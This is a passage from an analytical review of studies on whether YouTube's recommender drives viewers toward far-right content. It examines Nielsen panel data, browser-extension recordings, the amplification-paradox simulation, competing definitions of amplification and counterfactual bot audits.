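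Horta Ribeiro also argues that supply and demand cannot explain why commenters moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. He thinks the far right had found a place to draw in new people, rather than just a place where existing white supremacists found videos they liked. Munger and Phillips could reply that these commenters had far-right tastes all along and took time to find the channels that suited them. Comments show what people watched but not what they believed beforehand, so they can't settle the question. Horta Ribeiro complained that journalists kept describing his audit as a study of "the algorithm", although its findings were much more about how users moved.

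### Four years of browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. These users watched more than 21 million videos.

The researchers took labels for 974 political channels from the two 2019 audits and merged them into six categories, from far left to far right. One category, anti-woke, included the Intellectual Dark Web and men's rights channels. About 20% of the videos were no longer available, so the researchers trained a model to estimate their category from what people watched and read around the same time.

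News of all kinds made up 11% of viewing time, and the labelled channels about 3%. In an average month, around 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right content and 764,000 watched anti-woke content. Political viewing was mostly far right for 0.05% of users, a group that shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016.

Although the committed far-right audience was not growing, far-right videos' share of all viewing time nearly doubled, from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The anti-woke share more than tripled, from 0.31% to 1.02%. Fixed tastes alone can't explain the rise in the far-right share, but more appealing videos or better-targeted recommendations could.

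### Movement between audiences

Each month, Hosseinmardi and colleagues grouped people by the type of political channel that dominated their viewing, then checked which group they were in the next month. Most of those who still watched political videos stayed in the same group. About 4% of the right-wing group moved to the far right, compared with 2% of the anti-woke group, 1% of the centre group and almost none of the left group. In the other direction, 6% of the far-right group moved to anti-woke channels. The researchers concluded that anti-woke channels were not a gateway to the far right.

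That conclusion is too strong if a gateway only has to raise the risk, because anti-woke viewers were twice as likely as centrist viewers to move to the far right. A monthly rate of 2% could also add up to more than a fifth of the original anti-woke group within a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22) if a different 2% of the remaining viewers moved each month. The true share is probably much lower, since some people move back and forth and others stop watching political videos.

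The low monthly rates and the finding of Ribeiro and his co-authors that around 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had previously commented only on milder channels can both be true, because the two studies start from different groups. The panel study measures the share of milder channels' viewers who move to the far right, while the 40% figure is the share of alt-right commenters who came from milder channels.

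Suppose 100,000 people watch alt-lite channels and 1% of them move on to the alt-right. If the alt-right audience is 2,500 people, those 1,000 newcomers make up 40% of it. A large share of the alt-right audience can therefore come from alt-lite channels even if very few alt-lite viewers make the move. We can't tell from either percentage whether a recommendation caused anyone to move.

### Tastes outside YouTube

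Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked for signs of the recommender's influence. They first compared people's viewing on YouTube with the news sites they visited elsewhere, using a risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance that a member of a YouTube group visits far-right sites ÷ chance that an average YouTube user does

The ratio was about 3 for the far-right group and 2.2 for the anti-woke group. The researchers took this as a sign that people bring their political tastes to YouTube, since its recommender doesn't choose which news sites they read.

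This is reasonable evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the reading or the viewing came first. Someone who acquired far-right views from YouTube would probably start reading far-right websites too. Reading those sites may also affect what YouTube recommends. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that many news sites include Google services, which could give YouTube information about what its users read. The recommender could then be part of the reason someone's viewing matches their reading.

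### How people reached the videos

The researchers also recorded the page each person visited immediately before a video. The table gives the percentage of views that came from each source.

| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36 | 39 | 32 | 40 |
| YouTube homepage | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Search | 6 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| A channel's page | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
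| Another website | 41 | 36 | 40 | 34 |
| Other YouTube pages | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In data from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 44% of far-right views may have come from recommendations. That includes the 36% that followed another video and the 8% that came from the homepage, which YouTube fills with personalized recommendations. The researchers count only the first group when they stress how few views followed another video, and they group the homepage with other websites and searches, for a combined 55%.

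The same correction raises the figure for left-wing videos to 51%. This makes recommendations look more important overall, but gives no sign that they favoured the far right. If anything, far-right videos depended on recommendations less than left-wing or anti-woke videos did.

Even the corrected figures are rough. Some people reached the next video by clicking a link in the description of the one they were watching, which isn't a recommendation. Others had several browser tabs open, and the researchers may have attributed a view to another website when YouTube had suggested the video in a background tab. They therefore treat their figure for views that followed another video as a minimum.

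### Late in the session

If recommendations led people toward the far right as they watched, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated videos as part of one session if the gaps between them were short, generally under an hour. To compare sessions of different lengths, they gave each video a position from 0 (first) to 1 (last):

position = (video's number in the session − 1) ÷ (number of videos in the session − 1)

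In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right viewing was spread almost evenly from start to finish, with slightly more near the beginning. Far-right videos also made up a smaller share of longer sessions than of shorter ones, mainly because people who watched for a long time watched less news.

This is good evidence against a rabbit hole within a single sitting, but much weaker evidence against gradual change, because YouTube keeps a user's history between visits. Caleb Cain, the young man in Kevin Roose's profile, described a change that took years. His viewing could have become more extreme from month to month even if it changed little during any one evening.

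Hosseinmardi and colleagues found some sign of longer-term change in people who watched several videos of one type in a single session. Those who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later watched about 31 seconds more far-right content per day than similar people who had never watched more than one per session. The increase for anti-woke videos was almost twice as large as for other types. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people may watch four videos in a row because they are already interested.

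The panel also didn't record viewing on phones. Munger and Phillips cite internal Google data showing that mobile devices accounted for 60% of YouTube viewing by January 2018. If people using the phone app start from the homepage more often than desktop users do, and follow links from other websites less often, desktop records would understate the importance of recommendations.

### Recording what YouTube recommended

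Nielsen's records show what people watched but not the recommendations they ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) uses data on both from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020, after YouTube's 2019 changes. The extension saved a copy of each video page, including the recommendations and the subscribe button, which showed whether the viewer already followed the channel. Half of the participants took part for at least 133 days.

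The researchers compiled a list of 290 "extremist" channels from academic studies and watchdog groups, most of them on the far right. A second list of 322 "alternative" channels covered the alt-lite, the Intellectual Dark Web, men's rights activists and critics of social-justice movements. The podcast host Joe Rogan accounted for 26% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video, but most of them watched very little. Just 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. Viewing of mainstream media channels was also concentrated, but less so, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of views.

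In the 2022 preprint of their study, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues report that the heaviest viewers of extremist videos spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube, counting videos of every kind. The median for all participants was 12 minutes.

Concentration on this scale makes it unlikely that YouTube was leading many ordinary viewers to watch a lot of extremist video. The recommender could still have influenced the few who did, because the totals would look the same if recommendations had turned seven susceptible people into heavy viewers.

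People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views, and subscribers to the specific channel being watched accounted for 55%. Subscribers averaged about 15 minutes a week on extremist channels, while non-subscribers who had watched any extremist video averaged only a few seconds a week.

The recommendations people clicked also suggest strong demand. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 54% led to other extremist or alternative videos, compared with 74% of the recommendations that viewers followed. These viewers therefore chose such videos more often than they would have by clicking at random. YouTube still recommended many such videos to them, which is the filter bubble that audits using artificial accounts had found. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and all other videos, which together made up 96%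 of viewing.

Like Nielsen's panel, the study covered only desktop browsing. Its volunteers also leaned left. Chen and colleagues report that, even after statistical weighting, 20% of those who installed the extension were Republicans, compared with 31% of the full survey sample. The study may therefore have missed some of the people most likely to watch right-wing channels.

### Counting rabbit holes

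Critics had rarely defined "rabbit hole" precisely. Chen and colleagues set four conditions for one and counted how many video visits and participants remained after adding each condition.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video comes from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
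| The person doesn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person doesn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way, and the rest of the 3% reached alternative channels. The researchers sometimes describe the 3% as a share of non-subscribers and sometimes as a share of all participants, but the difference is small because fewer than one in ten participants subscribed to such channels.

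Some of these events look fairly harmless. In one of three examples that Chen and colleagues describe, a participant watched a WIRED video about the races of Middle-earth, then followed a recommendation to a video about ancient Ireland and the Celts. The recommendation was included because the second video's channel, Survive the Jive, was on the extremist list. Another example is much closer to what critics fear. A participant went from a video titled "Stop The Steal.us" to one claiming there was outstanding evidence of fraud in the 2020 election.

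In other ways the definition is too narrow. It excludes homepage recommendations, movement from one extremist channel to a worse one, and anything a person watches on a channel after subscribing to it. Suppose someone follows a recommendation to an extremist channel in August, subscribes the next day and watches 200 of its videos by December. The study would record one rabbit hole and 200 views by a subscriber. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

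If 3% of users on a platform of 250 million had such an experience, that would be 7.5 million people. With the study's margin of error, the share could be 2% to 4%, or 5 to 10 million people.

But many of these people may have watched one video and never returned, which isn't radicalization. The number of new extremists would be 7,500 if one in 1,000 of the 7.5 million eventually adopted extremist views, but only 75 if one in 100,000 did. We can't tell from the study which is closer, because 3% of its sample is only about 35 people and it didn't track changes in their beliefs.

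### Whether the taste came first

The demand account holds only if people had extreme tastes before YouTube recommended extreme videos to them. Subscriptions are weak evidence of this, because someone may discover a channel through a recommendation and subscribe later. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a report of experiments on YouTube, makes the same point about the findings of Chen and colleagues.

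The surveys provide better evidence. In late 2018, many participants had answered questions about hostile sexism, such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Their answers predicted what they watched almost two years later. For each additional point on the five-point scale, expected time on extremist channels rose about fivefold, from a few seconds a week at the bottom to 51 minutes at the top. The top estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 7 to 353 minutes.

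The result also depends on whether the statistical model controls for party identification. When Chen and colleagues controlled for it, the link between sexism and time on extremist channels fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. They left party out of the main analysis because they were concerned that sexism may itself influence which party people identify with, in which case controlling for party would hide part of sexism's effect. The link between sexism and time on alternative channels was significant either way.

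Some participants may have watched their first extremist video before their attitudes were measured in 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have introduced some participants to these channels and made them more resentful before they took the survey. People open to such recommendations might also have subscribed before 2019, in which case the study would have found few people newly drawn in during 2020.

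Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed the same people in August 2021 and August 2022 and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. Both times, they asked whether participants would support organizations that broke the law or used violence for a cause the participants agreed with. Among those with enough viewing data, 52 had become considerably more willing to support such organizations, and 286 had changed little.

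The videos watched by the 52 contained 13% more language expressing grievance and 7% more expressing anger. The researchers then tested whether the language of newly uploaded videos helped predict what people would watch a few days later, beyond what their past viewing predicted. For the 52, it did so for three of six types of language: anger, power and references to out-groups. What they watched predicted the language of later uploads only for anger.

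This appears to favour supply over demand, because the viewers seem to have followed the creators, but the evidence is fairly weak. For each comparison, Chandio and Nithyanand reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. A war or an election can also lead creators to make angry videos and viewers to watch them a few days later, without either group influencing the other.

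The 52 people especially favoured channels including CNN, MSNBC and Ben Shapiro's show, so most of this was ordinary political news rather than extremist video. Angry language in the videos they watched decreased over the year, while they became more willing to support lawbreaking or violence.

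## Why the two kinds of study disagree

Audits measure what the recommender offers, and panel studies measure what people watch. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) points out that neither is enough to show how much bias recommenders cause.

Both sets of findings can be correct. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why a recommender that favours extreme content would not drive people to consume it. They explain this with a simulation in which the recommender offers increasingly extreme items to users who click at random, but users who choose by taste rarely accept them.

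### The simulated platform

The simulation has 600 users, numbered from the most left-wing (1) to the most right-wing (600). It also has 600 items: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning how much that user values it:

utility of an item to user i = γ × C(600, i) × B(i + α, 600 − i + β) ÷ B(α, β)

Here C(600, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from 600, and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The formula produces a curve across the political spectrum, where α and β determine where the curve peaks and how narrow it is, and γ determines the area under it. Far-right items (α = 16, β = 1) appeal almost entirely to users at the right-hand end, while centre items (α and β both 1.3) have broad appeal. By this formula, the user in the exact middle values a centre item about 3,000 times as much as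 a far-right one.

The recommender has no access to these utilities. It uses collaborative filtering, so it knows only which items each user has consumed. For each user it finds the ten others with the most similar records, then scores every item:

score = total similarity of the neighbours who consumed the item ÷ total similarity of all ten neighbours

If all ten are equally similar and four of them consumed the item, its score is 0.4. In each round, the recommender shows the user 20 items they haven't yet consumed. The average user goes through 60 rounds.

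Users pick one of the 20 items shown in each round. Under random choice, every item is equally likely to be picked. Under utility-informed choice, an item's chance of being picked is its utility divided by the total utility of all 20.

Suppose the recommender shows a centrist 3 far-right items with a utility of 0.01 each and 17 other items with a utility of 1 each. Someone choosing at random would pick a far-right item 15% of the time (3/20). The centrist, choosing from the same items in proportion to their utility, would pick one about 0.2% of the time (0.03/17.03). An audit that assumed random choice would therefore overstate the centrist's far-right viewing by a factor of about 85.

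### What the simulations found

The researchers first let all users choose by utility, which gave the recommender a full set of records. They then picked random users, replaced each one's record with a single starting item, and followed what happened next.

In the first simulation, these users chose at random, much like the bots in an audit. Far-left and far-right items took up a growing share of their recommendations wherever they started. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the share began close to what a random draw would give and ended about a third above it. This is probably because the few users who like far-right items have each consumed many of the 75 in the catalogue. One click on such an item makes a newcomer resemble those users, whose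 records contain most of the other far-right items.

In the second simulation, users chose by utility. Those who started with a centre item rarely received far-right or far-left recommendations and rarely chose them. To judge whether the recommender had amplified a topic, the researchers compared what users consumed with the topic's relative utility:

relative utility = total utility of the topic's items to the user ÷ total utility of all 600 items to the user

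This is the share of the topic that users would consume if they chose by taste from the whole catalogue, without a recommender. No group chose extreme items more often than this, so by the researchers' definition the recommender deamplified those items. Even users who started on the far right did not receive substantially more far-right items than in the first simulation. By the formula above, the most right-wing user would choose far-right items about 60% of the time.

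Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that when the recommender underserves people in this way, they turn to subscriptions and other websites, as the panel studies found. They also stress that the result depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme, so videos about Japanese carpentry might follow the same pattern.

The model explains ordinary viewers better than committed ones. Chen and colleagues recorded the recommendations YouTube showed beside extremist videos, and over half led to other extremist or alternative videos. Those two categories together are broader than the model's far-right category, but the gap between this share and the model's suggests that YouTube gives committed viewers much more of what they want than the simulated recommender does.

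### What counts as amplification

The recommender in the first simulation amplified far-right items if we compare the 17% with their share of the catalogue, but not if we compare it with the tastes of a far-right user. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found that people use "amplification" to mean three things: that content reached more people than it would have under a different design, that a platform simply showed it, or that a platform showed it to users who hadn't asked for it. To measure a recommender's effect, we have to compare it with another design, and the choice of that design can reverse the answer.

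Suppose that 10% of the videos a person watches are far right:

| Baseline | Far-right share under the baseline | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the person follows, newest first | 5% | Doubled it |
| The whole catalogue, chosen at random | 12.5% | Cut it by a fifth |
| The whole catalogue, chosen by the person's own utility | 40% | Cut it by three quarters |

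**Chronological feed.** This is a practical baseline on platforms where people follow accounts. When Twitter introduced a personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used that group to calculate:

amplification = (share of personalized-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

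If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second see a party's tweets, the amplification is 50%. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 112% for Labour politicians as a group and 176% for Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties generally had less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that ranking favours the extremes.

Even with an agreed baseline, results can depend on whether a study measures parties or individual politicians. Huszár and colleagues found that the main right-wing party was amplified significantly more than its left-wing rival in six of seven countries, but they found no significant link between individual politicians' parties and their amplification. Both findings can be true because politicians in the same party may reach many of the same people.

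A chronological feed isn't neutral either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models one by dividing users' attention among the accounts they follow in proportion to how much each account posts. If someone follows a conspiracy theorist who posts nine times a day and a newspaper that posts once, 90% of the feed comes from the conspiracy theorist. Compared with that feed, a ranker that showed equal amounts of each would appear to suppress the conspiracy theorist. Stray and colleagues point out that a chronological baseline makes little sense for YouTube, because a list of every new video in order would be useless.

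In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used the chronological feed as a baseline and gave their bots preferences, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had recommended. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model with a fixed political and demographic persona decided what each account liked and whom it followed. The personalized feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological one.

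Amplification therefore persisted when the bots had tastes. However, Morosini and colleagues measured what X showed the accounts, not whether the accounts consumed more of it than their tastes would predict, so the result doesn't contradict the paradox model.

The whole catalogue is an easy baseline to calculate in a simulation, but outsiders can't see everything on YouTube. This baseline also treats any match with a user's interests as amplification, even showing gardening videos to gardeners.

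**The user's own utility** is the baseline that comes closest to testing whether a recommender gives people more of something than they want. Nobody can observe utility directly, so researchers use substitutes. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, compare the share of recommendations that carry a content warning with the share in the user's history. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the rate at which TikTok showed bots videos matching their interests before it had noticeably adapted to those interests. A real user's history is a poor guide to taste, though, if earlier recommendations influenced it.

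Another problem with relative utility as a baseline is that it assumes people can already choose from everything. Someone who has never heard of a white nationalist channel can't choose it, however much they might like it. If a recommender shows them the channel, this counts as meeting demand in the model, but critics of YouTube would call it the first step toward radicalization.

### Fixed tastes with a different ranker

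Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. The model shows that a simple recommender with plausible settings can produce both the audit findings and the panel findings, but it does not show that YouTube's recommender works this way. They tested only one set of parameters, and their recommender gives equal weight to every item a user has consumed.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, got a different result with a ranker that rewards likes and shares. They first measured how 432 Americans chose among ten news articles about the same event. People preferred articles that matched their politics, and they were about 9% more likely to click an article for each step it moved up the list. After clicking, about half of people with strongly left-wing or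 right-wing views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

The researchers then showed 1,534 people one of two article rankings, which changed as participants used them. In the neutral version, each click earned an article one point and everyone saw the same list. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users had separate lists, and a like or share earned an article an extra 100 points. Left-leaning and right-leaning users of this second version clicked about 20% more often on the most partisan articles from their own side than those who saw the neutral version. Centrists' choices did not differ significantly between the two.

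The most partisan users had more influence on the separate lists because they liked and shared more. Articles they favoured rose to the top, where less partisan users on the same side were more likely to click them. On the list for right-leaning users, the most right-wing articles ranked 3.2 on average, compared with 7.7 on the neutral list.

Each person chose only one article per topic, so a gradual change in taste can't explain the result. A recommender can therefore increase partisan consumption even when people's tastes stay the same. This limits how far the second simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applies to platforms that reward active engagement.

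The finding is less alarming than the word "extremism" in the title suggests, because the most partisan category included ordinary left-wing and right-wing outlets as well as far-left and far-right ones. D'Ignazi and colleagues also tested separate lists and rewards for likes together, so only their simulations indicate how much each contributed. In those simulations, separate lists had the stronger effect.

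### Tastes that change

The paradox model also holds tastes fixed, so it can't show whether recommendations change them. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how much depends on that assumption. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who reject its recommendations may find them elsewhere:

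chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × harmful items' share of the user's total utility

If a user accepts 80% of recommendations and harmful items make up 10% of total utility, the chance of harm is 2%. Better recommendations that raise acceptance to 90% reduce that chance to 1%. The researchers prove that when users' tastes are fixed, the recommendations that attract the most clicks also cause the least harm.

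That is no longer guaranteed when people's tastes move toward what they consume. If the better recommendations also raised the harmful share of utility from 10% to 30%, the chance of harm would be 3%, higher than at the start. Chee and colleagues tested this with simulated users and real film ratings, counting films with the most severe parental warnings as harmful. For action films, the chance of harm was 7.1% with a recommender that ignored changes in taste and 5.5% with one that planned for them.

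Before the paradox paper appeared, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook had studied changing tastes in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021). They assumed that users' preferences shift slightly toward recommended items they like. Under collaborative filtering, even a slight preference for a category could then lead to an ever higher concentration of it. If a user had some initial interest in problematic content, that content became more likely to appear over time, even if it was rare in the catalogue. This would fit the panel studies, in which a small group did most of the extreme viewing, but it does not explain how someone with no interest would begin.

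In other models, political opinions can change. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated a continuous feed in which watching a video shifts the viewer's opinion. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to become polarized, while those already polarized did not become more so. Giving some weight to videos popular with everyone reduced polarization.

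These results depend on how the modellers assume people respond to opposing views. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), if people only move toward the opinions they see, a platform that ignores opinion when choosing content brings them together, and one that shows them like-minded content keeps them in separate groups. If opposing views can also repel people, the platform that ignores opinion produces the most polarization, and strongly like-minded feeds drive people apart most slowly.

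The period a simulation covers can matter as much as its assumptions about people. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, retraining the recommender as users' choices accumulated. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption. But variety fell over the two years at every level of reliance, even among users who ignored recommendations entirely. The recommender can't be the whole cause of that decline, since the simulated users also tended to return to items they had chosen before.

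## Comparing real viewing with recommender-only viewing

A simulation can show only what a recommender might do. Homa Hosseinmardi, who led the 2020 study of Nielsen browsing records, and five co-authors tested YouTube's actual recommender in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their automated accounts first copied what a real person had watched, then let YouTube's recommendations decide what came next. The researchers called these accounts counterfactual bots because each shows what a person might have watched if they had stopped choosing for themselves. Two of the co-authors, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, had also built the amplification paradox model.

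### How the bots worked

In each run, four bots logged in to YouTube accounts with no viewing history and watched the same 60 videos that one person had watched, in the same order. YouTube then had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot followed a different rule:

- The control bot continued with the videos the person had actually watched.
- The "up next" bot always played the first suggestion in the sidebar.
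- The random sidebar bot picked one of the top 30 sidebar suggestions.
- The random homepage bot picked one of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The viewing histories came from a newer Nielsen panel, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took 24,871 sequences of 120 videos each from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140. They grouped the sequences by the kind of news in the first 60 videos. Only 144 sequences, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos.

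A random sample would have included very few far-right viewing sequences, so the researchers deliberately chose more. Their 125 "focal users" were 32 centrist sequences and 93 far-right ones, which they divided into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) far-right viewing. Some people account for more than one focal user, since the 93 far-right sequences came from at most 90 people. The researchers repeated most runs because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations.

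They scored every channel's partisanship from left (negative) to right (positive), based partly on data about Reddit communities. The average score was zero and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.08. Channels within 0.08 of zero counted as centre, those from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and those above 0.16 as far right, with matching categories on the left. A channel could therefore count as far right by being strongly partisan without being white nationalist.

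The researchers then defined a user's preference by subtraction:

preference = partisan score of the control bot's videos − partisan score of a recommender-only bot's videos

If the control bot's videos average 0.18 and the "up next" bot's average 0.06, the preference is 0.12. A positive number means the person chose videos further to the right than the recommender would have supplied.

### What the bots watched

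For the centrist users, all four bots stayed close to zero. The 2023 preprint of *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* reports a small gap between the control bot and the others, with an effect size below 0.2. For the far-right users, all three recommender-only bots watched videos that were less partisan than the control bot's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

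A separate experiment with users who mostly watched far-left videos gave similar results. So did one in which the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to those viewers' three most-visited channels. The researchers also compared the videos' popularity instead of their partisan scores and found no consistent difference between the bots, so the recommender wasn't simply moving far-right viewers on to more popular videos.

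These results are more convincing because the researchers classified users by their first 60 videos only. Some people probably counted as heavy far-right viewers because of an unusual few weeks, and would have returned to milder videos on their own. That shift would make the control bots' viewing less partisan and shrink the gap, so it can't explain why the gap was so large.

On average, the bots that automatically followed YouTube's suggestions did not end up further from the centre than the people they copied. They should have if YouTube had been leading ordinary viewers toward the extremes. This is strong evidence against the simplest rabbit-hole story, in which someone leaves autoplay on and ends up watching extreme videos.

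The comparison is weaker evidence about rare cases. If one centrist viewer in 100 were led to the far right, a random sample of 32 would have a 72% chance of including no such viewer (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). Averages can also hide extreme videos, since a far-left and a far-right video average to near zero.

Bots that followed only recommendations watched less partisan content than heavy far-right viewers, but so would a bot that picked videos at random from all of YouTube. The comparison therefore doesn't show that YouTube stopped recommending partisan videos to these viewers. In a later experiment, bots that kept watching far-right videos continued to receive sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as before.

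This helps explain the contrast with the audit by Haroon and colleagues, in which right-wing accounts received more partisan recommendations as they kept following them. That audit compared later recommendations with earlier ones, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what a real person chose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also argue that audits of this kind assume a much higher concentration of extreme videos than any real user watches.

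### Bursts of far-right viewing

The 2020 panel study had linked bursts of far-right viewing to more far-right viewing later, but couldn't show whether users' tastes or YouTube's recommendations were responsible. The researchers returned to the question by looking at the last six videos the bots copied before their viewing diverged.

The gap between users and bots widened as the number of far-right videos in those six rose from two to four. It was positive in every case but one: after two far-right videos, the "up next" bot was indistinguishable from the control. The researchers concluded that bursts occur because the user's taste has changed, "not because the recommender is suddenly recommending more such content".

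The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. A wider gap shows that users' viewing became more partisan relative to the bots', but both may have become more partisan. If the user's average rises by 0.06 after a burst and the bot's rises by 0.02, the gap grows by 0.04, even though the recommender did respond to the burst.

### Reading the regression table

The researchers also used a regression to predict the gap for each video in the second half of a run:

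gap = constant + (a × step) + (b × centre videos) + (c × right videos) + (d × far-right videos)

"Step" is the video's position in the second half, and the other three quantities count what the bots watched in the first half. The researchers estimated the equation separately for each rule:

| | Up next | Random sidebar | Random homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Each further step | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
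| Each centre video | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Each right video | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Each far-right video | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The researchers take the positive constants as confirmation that recommendations have a moderating effect. But a constant is the predicted gap when every other variable in the equation is zero. If they used plain counts, it describes someone who watched no centre, right or far-right videos, which is nothing like a typical centrist or far-right user.

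If the "up next" equation uses raw counts, it predicts a gap of −0.031 for someone who watched 60 centre videos (0.029 − 60 × 0.001), meaning the recommendations would be slightly to the right of that person's own choices. For someone who watched 30 centre and 30 far-right videos, it predicts +0.089, three times the constant. If the researchers first subtracted the average from each count, the constant instead describes someone with an average history. The article's main text doesn't specify which they did, so the direct comparison between groups is better evidence than the constants.

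The last row supports that comparison because each additional far-right video in someone's history widened the gap between their own choices and the recommender's under all three rules. The researchers also write that more centre viewing narrowed the gap, but the table shows the opposite sign for the random sidebar.

The step row is their evidence that viewing did not become more or less extreme as the bots continued, but three decimal places are not quite enough to establish this. A change of 0.0004 per video would round to 0.000 in the table but add up to 0.024 over 60 videos, nearly as much as the "up next" constant. The preprint marked the "up next" figure as statistically significant, but the published version did not.

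The equations account for only 3–7% of the video-to-video variation in the gap, so they describe average tendencies and would poorly predict what any one person is about to see.

### How quickly recommendations forget

Critics also say recommenders keep suggesting extreme videos to people who have lost interest in them. The researchers tested this by measuring YouTube's forgetting time, which is the number of videos someone must watch after changing their viewing habits before their recommendations match those of a person who never had the old habits.

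The study used the viewing histories of 44 users with medium or high far-right viewing. Some bots watched 30 videos from one of these histories, and others watched 120. The bots then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist, while a comparison group kept watching far-right videos.

After a bot switched from far-right videos to centrist ones, its sidebar recommendations looked the same as a centrist's within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared from them after 30 to 40. It made little difference whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120 before switching.

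The homepage was less partisan to begin with but changed more slowly. Its average score also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared 90 videos after the switch. These suggestions faded more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, the University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the study, Hosseinmardi offered Reissman and Gardiner an explanation. She said that homepage recommendations cater more to a person's preferences, while sidebar recommendations relate more to the video they are watching. If so, the sidebar result is less reassuring than it appears, because a sidebar that mainly follows the current video will become centrist when the viewer does, whether or not YouTube still has a record of the viewer's earlier interests. The homepage is a better test of whether YouTube retains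 those interests, and there the old interest persisted.

The bots also never went back to far-right videos. A person trying to give up these videos might click one of the few that remain on the homepage, which would signal to YouTube that they were still interested. Watching thirty videos also takes ten days for someone who watches three a day, but more than half a year for someone who watches one a week.

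TikTok's recommender appears to retain old interests for longer than YouTube's. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, had accounts they controlled signal that they no longer wanted to see a topic. The most effective signal was the "Not Interested" option, which is hard to find in the app. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. The YouTube test differed in that its bots replaced their old interest with a new one, but the 30-video figure for YouTube shouldn't be taken as typical of other platforms.

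### The missing comparison

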